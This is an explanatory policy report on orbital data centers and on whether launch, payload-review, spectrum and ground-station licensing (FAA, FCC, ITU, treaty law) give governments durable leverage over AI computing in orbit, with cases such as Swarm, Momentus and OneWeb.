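# Launch, spectrum and ground-station licensing as leverage over orbital data centers

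## Orbital data centers and the permissions they need

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, built mainly for computing rather than relaying signals or taking images. It carries processors like those that run artificial intelligence (AI) models on Earth, draws power from solar panels, sheds heat through radiators, and exchanges data with the ground by radio or laser. Small experimental versions are already in orbit. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites and their radio frequencies, approved Starmind, a SpaceX system of up to one million satellites. Several American competitors have also applied, but as Smith reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), only SpaceX has won approval so far.

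To put an orbital data center into service, an operator needs a licensed rocket, a national license for the satellites, and frequencies that a government has filed with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use. It also needs permission to use ground stations and to serve customers in each country. Each of these requirements gives some government leverage, meaning the power to make an operator accept terms by granting, withholding or withdrawing something the operator needs. Governments have long used that leverage to prevent radio interference and space debris. It is much less clear whether they could also use it to regulate the computing on board, or whether it would last once the hardware is out of reach in orbit.

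### How the systems work

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models such a system as a set of nodes. A node is the smallest spacecraft that an operator can deploy independently and that supplies a specified amount of electrical power to its computers. Compute nodes exchange data over optical (laser) links, and a smaller number of gateway nodes handle traffic with the ground. At 100 kilowatts per node, a system that supplies one gigawatt to its computers would need 10,000 working nodes, not counting spares.

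To reach the ground, the operator can build its own ground stations or buy relay service from an existing satellite network. An operator that buys relay service may hold few ground-station licenses of its own.

Turyshev also distinguishes between uses of orbital computing. A satellite can process images from nearby sensors so that less data has to be sent down, a communications network can host some computing alongside its relay work, and a fleet can do general computing for users on Earth, in competition with ordinary data centers. Most of the large proposals aim at general computing, the use most relevant to AI policy.

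### Why companies want to compute in orbit

The main attraction of putting data centers in orbit is sunlight. Most plans use a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, in which a satellite crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time and so stays in almost constant sun. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an analysis by the AI strategy research group Forethought, estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

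Delay on the ground is the other reason. Turyshev cites assessments that put US data-center electricity use at 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and project 325 to 580 by 2028. The shortage is often of grid connections, transmission lines and equipment rather than of annual energy supply. Some companies have installed gas turbines on site to avoid waiting years for a connection, but Forethought notes that turbines now have multi-year backlogs too. An orbital system needs no grid connection, no water for cooling and little land. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes Starmind as a way to avoid both the regulatory and the physical limits of ground facilities. The rules are mostly about power and land, but needing fewer permits is still part of the appeal.

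Whether orbital data centers can compete on cost is disputed. Forethought estimates that launch now costs roughly $1,500 per kilogram, and that orbital data centers would match the total cost of terrestrial ones at around $100 per kilogram. Reaching that price depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket becoming reusable many times over. In Forethought's middle scenario, one gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion over five years in orbit and $37.6 billion in a grid-connected facility, including chips in both cases.

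NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, reports a far worse ratio. It uses a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip, which puts the cost before chips at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. The model assumes a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram, which explains much of the disagreement. Assumptions about satellite costs also matter, since the model still gives $58.9 billion when launch costs $1 per kilogram. Turyshev's physics-based estimate is also cautious. For a representative design, it leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to cover both launch and satellite construction, while the launch price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone is several times higher.

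Forethought forecasts that, without transformative AI, orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but much of the new data center construction could happen there during the 2030s. If that is right, governments have a few years to write rules before large fleets exist.

### How far the plans have come

In May 2026 Christensen and Shi, in *To ODC or not to ODC* (2026), listed nine known plans for the Secure World Foundation, an organization concerned with the sustainable use of space. Five were American, two Chinese, one Indian and one Japanese. The main ones, with their status in early December 2026, are these:

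- **SpaceX, Starmind (US), up to one million satellites.** The FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The first Nvidia computers for the system are due to launch in 2027, as Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (2026).
- **Blue Origin, Project Sunrise (US), up to 51,600 satellites.** The company is waiting for an FCC decision. It plans to send data through TeraWave, a communications network that it aims to start deploying in late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026).
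- **Starcloud (US), up to 88,000 satellites.** This startup is also waiting for the FCC. It had launched one demonstration satellite by May 2026, and it raised $250 million in August, as Dina reported in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (2026).
- **Google and Planet, Project Suncatcher (US), 81 satellites in a reference design.** A prototype is in orbit, as Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). A larger launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket should follow in early 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).
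- **ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, Three-Body Computing Constellation (China), 2,800 satellites.** Twelve are in orbit and have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- **Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology (China), 16 satellites.** In May 2026 this was still a plan, with a reported $8.4 billion in credit lines behind it.

The hardware in orbit is tiny compared with these numbers. According to S&P Global, Kepler Communications' orbital data center has 44 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. One of Nvidia's new units for Starmind will hold 72. Dina calls booking launches the hard part of Starcloud's plan, because Falcon 9 is due to retire in 2028. In the papers for its stock offering, SpaceX warned investors of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies". An application to the FCC for a million satellites is therefore weak evidence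 that a million will fly, but better evidence of how companies intend to build and license these systems.

Christensen and Shi found that in their American filings, SpaceX, Blue Origin, Starcloud and Cowboy Space, which plans 20,000 satellites, all intend to move most of their data by laser and through communications constellations such as Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. The FCC's public notice of the SpaceX application describes the same design. SpaceX also asked for some radio spectrum, but on an unprotected basis, meaning it must not interfere with other users and cannot complain if they interfere with it.

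### One satellite, from factory to disposal

Suppose an American company builds a computing satellite, launches it from Florida, and sells its services in the United States and abroad. The table lists the permissions needed at each stage of the satellite's life. Other countries require broadly similar permissions but divide the work of granting them among different agencies.

| Stage | What happens | Permission | Who decides |
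|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | The company settles on orbits and frequencies | ITU filing | The US administration files; the ITU examines and records |
| Before launch | The company submits its plans for radio use, debris and disposal | Satellite license | FCC |
| Launch | A rocket company carries the satellite to orbit | Launch license, with a review of the payload | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
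| Arrival in orbit | The government adds the satellite to its national register and informs the United Nations | None for the company to seek, but registration fixes which state has jurisdiction | State Department |
| Testing and operation | Ground stations steer the satellite and exchange data with it | Ground-station license | The radio regulator of each country that hosts a station |
| Service abroad | The satellite serves users in another country | Market access, also called landing rights | That country's regulator |
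| Replacement | The company launches a successor | A licensed launch, and a new or amended satellite license if the successor falls outside the old one | FAA and FCC |
| Disposal | The satellite leaves its orbit and burns up in the atmosphere | Usually none; the disposal plan in the satellite license applies | FCC |

The stages overlap. An ITU filing can precede launch by years, and an operator may still be seeking market access in some countries long after it has begun service in others.

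The company that does the computing does not hold all of these permissions. The rocket company normally holds the launch license. If the data reaches Earth through Starlink, SpaceX or its local partners hold the ground-station licenses. A government that wants to impose terms on the computing company may therefore have to do so through a supplier. SpaceX is different because it owns the rocket, the relay network and the computing satellites, and has also owned an AI developer since it acquired xAI.

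Ground stations abroad need permission from their host states, which could refuse or withdraw that permission. NSDPI describes how China has built partnerships and stations across Africa, South America and other regions for telemetry, tracking and command, the link an operator uses to monitor and steer a satellite.

An operator that wants to maintain its computing capacity has to keep launching replacement satellites, which means returning to the regulator. Nobody plans to send technicians to repair these satellites. Forethought assumes that a fleet loses about 9 percent of its computing capacity each year to failures, and that its hardware lasts five years.

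The permissions in the table were developed to address rocket safety, radio interference, debris and national security, not to regulate computing. Christensen and Shi describe a long-standing gap in US law over novel activities in space, including orbital data centers. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certification process in March 2026, but by May the House of Representatives had not advanced any bill to give an executive agency binding authority.

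### The treaty rules behind the permissions

National licenses rest on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which all the major space powers belong. Four of its articles matter here.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty provides that outer space "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A data center in Dublin falls under Irish law because it is in Ireland, but no state can claim an orbit as its territory, so an orbital data center has no host country. A government that wants to control one has to work through the company, the satellite, or the people and equipment on the ground.

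Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. It says that such activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so the duty does not end at launch. But the treaty does not define the appropriate state or list what a state must supervise. A government that checks radio use and debris but never asks what the processors are doing could argue that it has complied.

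Under Article VII, a launching state is liable if the object harms another state or its people. A launching state is one that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and depends on fault for damage in space. One satellite can have several launching states, and each has a financial reason to care about what it allows to fly. This liability covers collisions and falling debris but applies poorly to harm from AI. The convention defines damage as death, injury, impairment of health, or loss of property, and a cyberattack by a model in orbit would not easily fit that definition.

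The state of registry is the launching state that lists a space object in its register. Article VIII provides that this state "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object" while it is in space. If there are several launching states, the Registration Convention of 1975 requires them to agree on which of them will register the object. A satellite on the US register therefore remains under US jurisdiction wherever it flies, although lawyers disagree about some cases that involve more than one state.

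These articles mention activities, objects and crews, but not data. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has published an argument that, because of this omission, no legal framework governs who owns data in space, how companies use it or where it goes. That is right about the treaty but too strong in general, because a company with offices, staff and customers in a country usually has to obey that country's data laws, and moving a processor into orbit does not by itself release it from them.

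### Compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware used to train and run it. It relies on hardware being easier to control than software. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it at almost no cost, and a government may never know. Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make and that developers need in large numbers, and the buildings that house them draw a great deal of power. A government can restrict chip exports, require data centers to identify their customers or report very large training runs, and send inspectors. As a last resort, it can cut the power or seize the machines.

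Putting data centers in orbit could weaken several of these tools. Inspectors cannot visit them, no local utility can disconnect them, and no state has territorial authority over them. Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit uncertainty about jurisdiction in space. It adds that cheap orbital computing probably depends on one launch company, SpaceX. This could help a regulator, which would have only one company to deal with, but it could also make a government so dependent on SpaceX that a threat to withhold a license would not be credible.

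Putting data centers in orbit helps regulators in some ways. The chips still come from factories on Earth and have to pass through a launch site. The satellites are also hard to hide. Szondy says a Starmind satellite is 70 to 75 meters long. The area of its solar panels limits the power available for computing, but outside observation would not reveal what the computers are doing with that power.

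Rules that apply only to large training runs would cover little of the work done by orbital data centers used mainly for inference, which is the running of models that developers have already trained. NSDPI expects training to go to orbit first, because it can run in batches and tolerate delay. Forethought expects that limited bandwidth between satellites would probably restrict early systems to inference. The evidence so far leans toward Forethought's view. Starcloud did train a language model in orbit in late 2025, but its new funding is for inference, and the Three-Body satellites have been running an existing model.

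### The claim that licensing gives durable leverage

Licensing might make up for some of this lost control. If an operator has to keep coming back to governments for permission, the governments could use those permissions to set terms for the computing, even though it happens outside their territory. This would work only if the leverage still binds the operator after launch and the operator can't escape it by going to another state.

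That claim combines six premises. Some may hold for a given kind of license while others don't, so the evidence on each kind has to be tested against all six.

1. **The operator needs the permission.** If a company can design its system to do without a license, for example by using lasers where it would have used radio, then a threat to refuse the license carries little weight.
2. **The law lets the regulator attach conditions about computing.** Agencies have only the powers that legislation gives them. Authority over frequencies or rocket safety may not stretch to the training of AI models.
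3. **Governments are willing to attach such conditions.** They may prefer to help their own companies. When the FCC approved Starmind, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that such constellations would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence".
4. **No other state will grant the permission on easier terms.** A strict licensing state loses its hold if the operator can get an equivalent license elsewhere and still launch, reach the ground and serve the same customers.
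5. **The need continues after launch.** A government that has given everything the operator will ever need from it has nothing left to withhold. The premise is stronger if the operator has to renew licenses, replace satellites or keep using ground stations.
6. **Governments can detect breaches and punish them.** A limit on training is of little use if no one outside the company can tell training from other work. The penalty also has to be one that a government would actually impose on a system that its own economy or military might by then rely on.

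## Launch licenses and payload review

Launch licensing is the most direct test of two of those premises: that the operator needs the permission, and that no other state will grant it on easier terms. Satellites need rockets to reach orbit, and few companies have rockets that could carry a large fleet. The government that licenses the rocket can also examine its payload before launch. In the United States, the FAA does both.

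### From application to liftoff

The FAA's authority comes from chapter 509 of title 51 of the US Code, which began as the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the act required the Department of Transportation both to promote commercial launch and to protect public safety, property, national security and foreign policy interests. The FAA does both on the department's behalf.

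The detailed rules are in Part 450 of the FAA's regulations, which has governed all launch licensing since March 2026. One Part 450 license can cover many missions, several versions of a rocket and more than one launch site, so a company that launches every few days doesn't have to apply for a new license each time. By March 2026 the FAA had issued only 14 Part 450 licenses, including one for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy (FAA, 2026).

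An applicant first consults the FAA about what the application must contain, a stage with no statutory deadline. Once the FAA accepts the application, it has 180 days to decide, though it can pause that period while it waits for missing information. Most of the work goes into the safety review, in which the applicant has to show that the risk to people on the ground stays below set limits. A policy review considers whether the operation as a whole would cause problems for national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations. The payload review covers similar issues for the cargo. The FAA also reviews environmental effects and requires insurance, or other proof of funds, to cover the largest loss it reasonably expects the launch to cause.

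The government keeps its power over a launch after licensing it. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition, suspension, and end of launches* lets the Secretary of Transportation stop a licensed launch immediately on finding that it would harm public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. Fines are a weaker form of leverage. The Congressional Research Service gives a maximum of $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and notes that in 2024 the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches. A company of SpaceX's size can easily absorb that amount, whereas a suspended license would cost it far more.

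### What the payload review covers

The FAA's rule on payloads, section 450.43, appears in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Payload review and determination*. It requires a favorable determination if the payload has all its other licenses and its launch would not jeopardize any of the following:

- public health and safety, or the safety of property
- US national security
- US foreign policy interests
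- the international obligations of the United States

The FAA consults the Defense Department on national security and the State Department on foreign policy and treaty obligations. It can also consult NASA and other agencies. If one of them raises a problem that would block the launch, the FAA has to explain it in writing, and the applicant can respond or change the application. If the FAA refuses the application, it must also give its reasons in writing, and the applicant can seek further review.

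The satellite's owner can request the review without waiting for the rocket company. The application must describe the payload's function, composition, ownership, orbit, hazardous materials and intended operations over its lifetime, and disclose any encryption of stored data or transmissions. Since March 2024, the FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) has required applicants to supply a complete manifest of what is on board. The FAA could therefore learn how many AI processors a satellite carries and what its owner plans to do with them. The agency can review a fleet of similar satellites as a class, but it must still verify each payload before launch.

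The FCC also licenses the satellite, so it is open to argument how much of an orbital data center falls under this review. The Congressional Research Service describes payloads regulated by the FCC or the Commerce Department as entirely outside the FAA's review. The exclusion in section 450.43 is narrower. It covers only "those aspects of payloads" that the FCC or Commerce regulates, which leaves the rest of the satellite to the FAA.

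The difference became important in 2026, when the FCC licensed Earendil-1, Reflect Orbital's satellite for reflecting sunlight toward Earth. According to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), the FCC treated concerns about the reflector itself as outside its authority over communications. If the FCC doesn't regulate what a satellite is for, section 450.43 leaves that aspect to the FAA.

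The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries* requires the Secretary of Transportation to check that a payload has every license it needs. If "no license, authorization, or permit is required", the Secretary may prevent the launch on safety, security or foreign policy grounds. An operator with an FCC license could therefore argue that this power does not cover its satellite. The FAA could reply that its separate power to prohibit licensed launches has no such limit. Its case would be stronger if it cited a specific security threat than if it objected to orbital computing in general. Whether the FAA could set terms for AI use is a further legal question.

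The clearest refusal on policy grounds came in May 2021, when the FAA denied a favorable determination to Momentus, a California company that wanted to fly its Vigoride transport spacecraft on a Falcon 9. Other agencies had warned the FAA that the company's foreign ownership posed a national security risk, since its founders were Russian. The next month Momentus signed an agreement with the Defense and Treasury departments that required the founders to give up their shares and the company to put a government-approved security director on its board. The FAA approved a later application, and Vigoride flew in May 2022.

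Momentus accepted terms about who owned and governed the company. That makes the case the best evidence that a US government can use payload review to obtain concessions that go well beyond launch safety. But Momentus was a small company with no rocket of its own, and the government had a conventional security concern.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14335, which President Trump signed in August 2025, told the Transportation Secretary to reconsider Part 450 and speed up licensing. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for commercial space licenses. In October it proposed five more rules. The main changes listed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* concern electronic applications and safety analyses.

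The FAA proposed three further changes on November 9, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). They cover when an operator must be able to abort a flight and how it calculates possible casualties. The proposals are not yet in force, and the comment period closes on December 9. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA also plans a broader overhaul of licensing in 2027.

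None of these proposals, as described, would remove a ground for refusing a payload. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that when the FAA proposed the environmental waivers, it said requirements protecting national security and foreign policy would stay. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an FAA advisory committee of industry and government members, asked for dozens of changes to Part 450 in March 2026. The headings of its *Recommendation Report* (2026) cover safety analysis, paperwork and environmental review, but not payload review.

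A voluntary certification for novel space activities could matter more. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce proposed it in March and is now setting it up, and the proposal lists orbital data centers as an example. An applicant would describe its mission once, and the office would circulate the description to other agencies. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) describes a presumption of approval and a normal limit of 120 days. The FAA could accept the office's review in place of its own inquiry into security, foreign policy and treaty obligations, while still checking safety itself.

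That would give the questions most relevant to AI to an office legally mandated to promote the industry. But it could also make the answers last longer. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) would have companies agree to report any material change to their certified activities. It also suggests that the FAA might be able to take enforcement action against a satellite operator that broke its commitments, insofar as those commitments fell within the FAA's authority.

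The scheme has barely started. In November the Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot and published a draft application form. Its director, Taylor Jordan, told Congress in July that fully closing the gaps might require powers the office doesn't have.

### Launching from another country

Under the U.S. Code, US citizens and companies organized under US law need a license from the FAA to launch a rocket anywhere in the world. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches its Electron rocket from New Zealand, therefore needs permission from both governments.

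The law is looser for foreign companies under American control. If such a company launches from another country's territory, it needs an FAA license only where the two governments have agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. If it launches from the high seas or anywhere else outside a country's territory, it needs a license unless an agreement gives jurisdiction to the foreign government.

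A larger gap is that these rules apply to whoever launches the rocket, not to the customers whose satellites it carries. An American company that buys space for a satellite on an Indian company's rocket doesn't need an FAA license, so the FAA doesn't review the payload.

Export law covers part of that gap. The Commerce Department controls exports of most commercial satellites, and the State Department controls the more sensitive ones. Shipping a satellite to a launch site in another country counts as an export to that country and may require a license. Launching it into space does not count as an export under the Commerce Department's rules. An American operator can therefore launch advanced AI chips from Florida without an export license, but may need one to send the same chips to a launch site in India.

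Chinese launch services are almost entirely closed to American satellites. Since 2013, US law has barred companies from launching American satellites or components from China or on Chinese government rockets unless the president grants a waiver. In the 2000s, the European company Thales Alenia Space tried to get around similar restrictions by marketing satellites without controlled American parts, and several flew on Chinese Long March rockets. In 2013, the company blamed American suppliers for selling it controlled parts as unrestricted ones. Makers of an orbital data center would have a harder time avoiding American technology because US companies design most of the leading AI chips.

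When the United States permits a foreign launch, it may rely on a technology safeguards agreement, which is an agreement between governments to protect American rocket and satellite technology at a foreign site. The host typically agrees to keep unauthorized people away from the hardware, let American officials control access to it, and return debris after an accident. The United States signed such agreements with New Zealand in 2016, the United Kingdom in 2020 and Australia in 2023. An older one covered American satellites on Russian rockets at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. If a host won't sign, its launch site can be unusable for American hardware. But the agreements are meant to prevent the spread of missile technology, and they don't regulate what a satellite does in orbit.

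New Zealand and the United Kingdom both regulate satellite owners more directly than the FAA does. New Zealand's Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act of 2017 requires a permit from a government minister for every payload launched from the country, and for payloads that New Zealanders launch from abroad. The minister considers safety, debris and international obligations, and can refuse a permit on grounds of national interest or national security.

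In 2019 New Zealand's cabinet added principles about the intended use of payloads. The government will not permit a payload that contributes to nuclear weapons programs or is intended to harm other spacecraft or systems on Earth. It also rules out payloads meant to support military or intelligence operations contrary to government policy, and those likely to cause serious or irreversible environmental harm. None of these principles mentions AI, but they show that a launch state can explicitly refuse a satellite because of its intended use, and a government could add a principle about computing in the same way. New Zealand itself has little leverage because its place in the launch market is small. Electron carries about 300 kilograms to low orbit, so a refusal there would hardly affect a company planning thousands of large satellites.

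The United Kingdom licenses companies that buy launches as well as those that conduct them. Its Outer Space Act of 1986 requires British companies to have a license to procure a launch overseas or to operate a satellite. The regulator must be satisfied that the activity won't endanger people or property, breach the country's international obligations or impair its national security. By contrast, an American company that bought a launch on an Indian rocket would need an FCC license for its radio links, but no general license for its activity in space.

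### Swarm's launch without a license

Swarm Technologies, a California startup, launched four communications satellites abroad after the FCC refused to license them. The company had applied for an experimental license in April 2017. The satellites, called SpaceBEEs, were each 10 centimeters square and less than 3 centimeters deep. The FCC refused in December because it doubted that tracking networks could follow objects that small reliably enough to warn other satellite operators of a collision.

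The satellites were launched anyway on January 12, 2018, on an Indian Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle that carried dozens of others. Swarm had booked the launch through an American broker. India's launch authorities did not stop it, and the FAA had no role because an Indian organization was operating the rocket. After the launch, Swarm exchanged signals with the satellites from a ground station in Georgia, again without permission.

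When the FCC found out, it suspended its approval for Swarm's next satellites, which were due to fly within weeks. Swarm settled in December 2018. It paid $900,000, accepted a compliance plan and agreed to notify the FCC before future launches. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly said the penalty was probably too small to deter others and that the bad publicity would be a stronger deterrent. In 2019 the FCC authorized Swarm to operate 150 satellites, and in 2021 SpaceX bought the company.

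Launch did not work as a control point in this case. The American refusal bound Swarm legally, but nobody at the Indian launch site enforced it. The FCC regained its leverage only because Swarm could not do business without more licenses. A company that wanted to launch a single computing satellite and never apply for another license would have had less to lose. Launching a large fleet despite a refusal would be much harder, because it would take many launches over several years and could not go unnoticed among dozens of other small payloads.

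### Russia's demands on OneWeb

In 2022 Russia, as the launch state, tried to dictate how OneWeb's satellites were used and who owned them. OneWeb, a London company building an internet constellation, had bought launches on Russian Soyuz rockets through the French company Arianespace. The British government had helped rescue OneWeb from bankruptcy in 2020 and owned part of it. By early March 2022, 428 of OneWeb's planned 648 satellites were in orbit, and 36 more were on a Soyuz at Baikonur.

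Russia had invaded Ukraine the week before, and Britain had imposed sanctions. On March 2 Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, announced that the rocket would not fly unless OneWeb guaranteed that its satellites would not serve military purposes and the British government gave up its stake in the company. The government refused to sell. On March 3 OneWeb's board suspended all launches from Baikonur, and Roscosmos took the rocket off the pad.

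OneWeb then went to SpaceX, whose Starlink network competes with its own, and announced an agreement on March 21. A deal with NewSpace India, the commercial arm of the Indian space agency, followed in April. Launches resumed in October 2022 on India's heaviest rocket, and SpaceX flew its first batch of OneWeb satellites in December. By the end of March 2023, OneWeb had more than 600 satellites in orbit, enough for global coverage. It had also recorded a loss of about $229 million, which included the satellites stranded at Baikonur.

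Russia delayed OneWeb's launches by more than seven months and cost the company a lot of money, but could not make it accept Russia's terms. Russia's demand for a guarantee against military use resembles what a government might ask of an orbital data center. It failed because the United States and India were willing to provide launches instead. Russia's position was unusually weak. After the invasion of Ukraine, an American launch company could expect political approval at home for taking OneWeb's business. India stayed neutral over the war, but had its own reason to help because OneWeb's largest shareholder was part of an Indian group, Bharti. An operator that the United States had turned away over a serious AI risk would find fewer governments eager to launch its satellites.

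### How strong a control point launch is

An orbital data center can use lasers to avoid some radio licenses, but it cannot reach orbit without a rocket. Even SpaceX, which builds its own rockets, needs an FAA license to fly them. The timing also favors the regulator, because before launch the operator has paid for satellites that earn nothing on the ground, and no customer yet depends on them. Refusing a license at this stage causes a delay, whereas shutting down a working system could interrupt services that the government itself uses.

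Alternatives are scarce for now. According to the Congressional Research Service, American commercial providers made 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60 percent of the world total, and SpaceX accounted for about five in six US launches. China came second with 68. The European, Indian and Japanese rockets that can lift heavy payloads fly far less often than Falcon 9. Other American launch companies have had trouble adding capacity. In the second week of November 2026, United Launch Alliance was preparing for its Vulcan rocket's first flight since a February anomaly, according to *What's Happening in Space Policy November 8-14, 2026* (2026).

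The payload review also gives Washington leverage over foreign companies, because it applies to foreign satellites on American rockets. A European operator that wanted to put thousands of computing satellites in orbit within a few years would probably have to fly at least some of them with SpaceX, and so go through the FAA.

The same concentration makes SpaceX hard to discipline. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, points out that OneWeb and Amazon Leo, Starlink's main rivals, already rely on SpaceX launches. NASA and the Defense Department do too. A general suspension of Falcon 9 would therefore hurt the government and SpaceX's competitors along with SpaceX. The FAA could avoid most of that damage by refusing only the computing satellites. Payload review is better suited to this than the launch license, which is one reason the scope of that review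 matters.

A rapid increase in launches would also strain the review. The FAA authorized 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025, and Walsh reports an agency forecast of up to 507 a year by 2036. By November 2026, according to Ryan, the FAA expected 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. The second forecast is about twenty times the first and looks more like an ambition than a prediction. At 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day, officials could not study each payload closely. They would have to approve classes of satellites in advance and trust operators to report changes. Any terms for computing would have to go into the class approval, and the FAA could revisit them when operators launch replacements.

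The American position will weaken as more heavy rockets enter service, especially if India or Europe can offer large numbers of launches. Export controls would still give Washington a say over satellites containing American chips that are sent to those countries for launch. They would not stop a Chinese operator that used Chinese chips and rockets, and an FAA refusal already has no effect on such an operator.

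## The satellite license and the FCC's Starmind decision

The FAA deals with a satellite mainly before and during launch. The FCC's license covers the years after launch and is the closest thing an American orbital data center has to a general operating license. Congress created the FCC in 1934 to regulate telephone, telegraph and radio, which helps explain why the reported terms of its Starmind approval concern radio links and debris rather than computing.

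### Why a radio regulator licenses satellites

Section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to transmit by radio without a license. Almost every satellite transmits, if only to report its position and condition, so almost every private American satellite needs the FCC's approval. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration assigns frequencies to the government's own satellites. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, notes that the FCC's control of spectrum also gives it a say over foreign satellites that use American ground stations or serve American customers. *Who Owns the Night Sky* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, calls the agency the "gatekeeper" for commercial satellites.

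The Communications Act requires the FCC to grant a license if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC has used that broad test to regulate orbital debris as well as radio, and since 2004 it has required satellite applicants in general to explain how they will limit debris. No other agency has general authority over private activity in orbit, so people who object to a satellite for other reasons tend to complain to the FCC too.

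### From application to license

Part 25 of the FCC's rules governed satellite licensing for decades. An applicant describes its orbits, frequencies and services, shows that it won't cause harmful interference, and submits a debris plan. FCC staff first check that the application is complete. For satellites outside geostationary orbit, this should take no more than 60 days, according to Viventine's *FCC Satellite Licensing*, an industry guide. The FCC then publishes a notice, and anyone has 30 days to comment or petition the FCC to deny the application. The Space Bureau, the FCC's satellite staff, makes most decisions and usually attaches conditions. A losing party can appeal to the commissioners who run the agency, and then to a federal court.

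Several Part 25 rules were meant to stop companies from hoarding spectrum. The FCC normally considered rival applications for the same frequencies together in a processing round, so that the first applicant couldn't shut out the others. The operator of a large constellation had to put half its satellites in service within six years and the rest within nine. It also had to post a surety bond, which started at $1 million, rose to $5 million over time, and could be forfeited if the operator missed its deadlines. An operator that fell behind normally kept the satellites it had in orbit but lost permission for the others.

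In 2022, the FCC tightened its debris rules, requiring operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their missions, down from 25 years under the earlier guideline. Applicants also had to show that each satellite had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding with a large object and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone when it fell back to Earth. Those limits are loose for a very large fleet. If a million satellites each just met them, the expected result would be about 1,000 collisions and 100 casualties.

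In October 2025 the FCC proposed to replace Part 25 with a new Part 100, and it adopted an order on the new rules in 2026. The FCC describes the new process as a "licensing assembly line", with modular applications and conditional grants. The order also covers processing rounds, deadlines, bonds, license terms and debris. Parts of an FCC order can take effect at different times, because the White House budget office must approve new paperwork requirements. *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) reports that Starmind came under new rules that require no bond from a system licensed outside a processing round, so the change to bonds was evidently in use by late November.

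### SpaceX's application and its opponents

SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometers high, and the FCC accepted the application for review five days later. On the application's first page, SpaceX cited the Kardashev scale, a hypothetical ranking of civilizations by the energy they use, which the FCC explained in a footnote to its public notice. According to the notice, SpaceX planned to use different versions of its satellites at different altitudes, so it was asking to fly hardware it had not finished designing.

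Objections were due by March 6. The petitioners included Kuiper Systems, which runs Amazon's Leo network; the satellite internet company Viasat; and the American Astronomical Society. The FCC later denied their petitions. SpaceX replied to them and to other commenters on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The filing argues SpaceX's side, and is scornful of Amazon and Viasat and much more polite to NASA, but it sets out most of the dispute.

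Amazon argued that the plan was speculative and anticompetitive, and that the fleet would form a "wall of satellites" in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that Amazon could not call the system unlikely to fly and also call it a threat to competition. But both claims could be true, because a license for a million satellites could discourage rivals and investors even if most of the satellites never flew.

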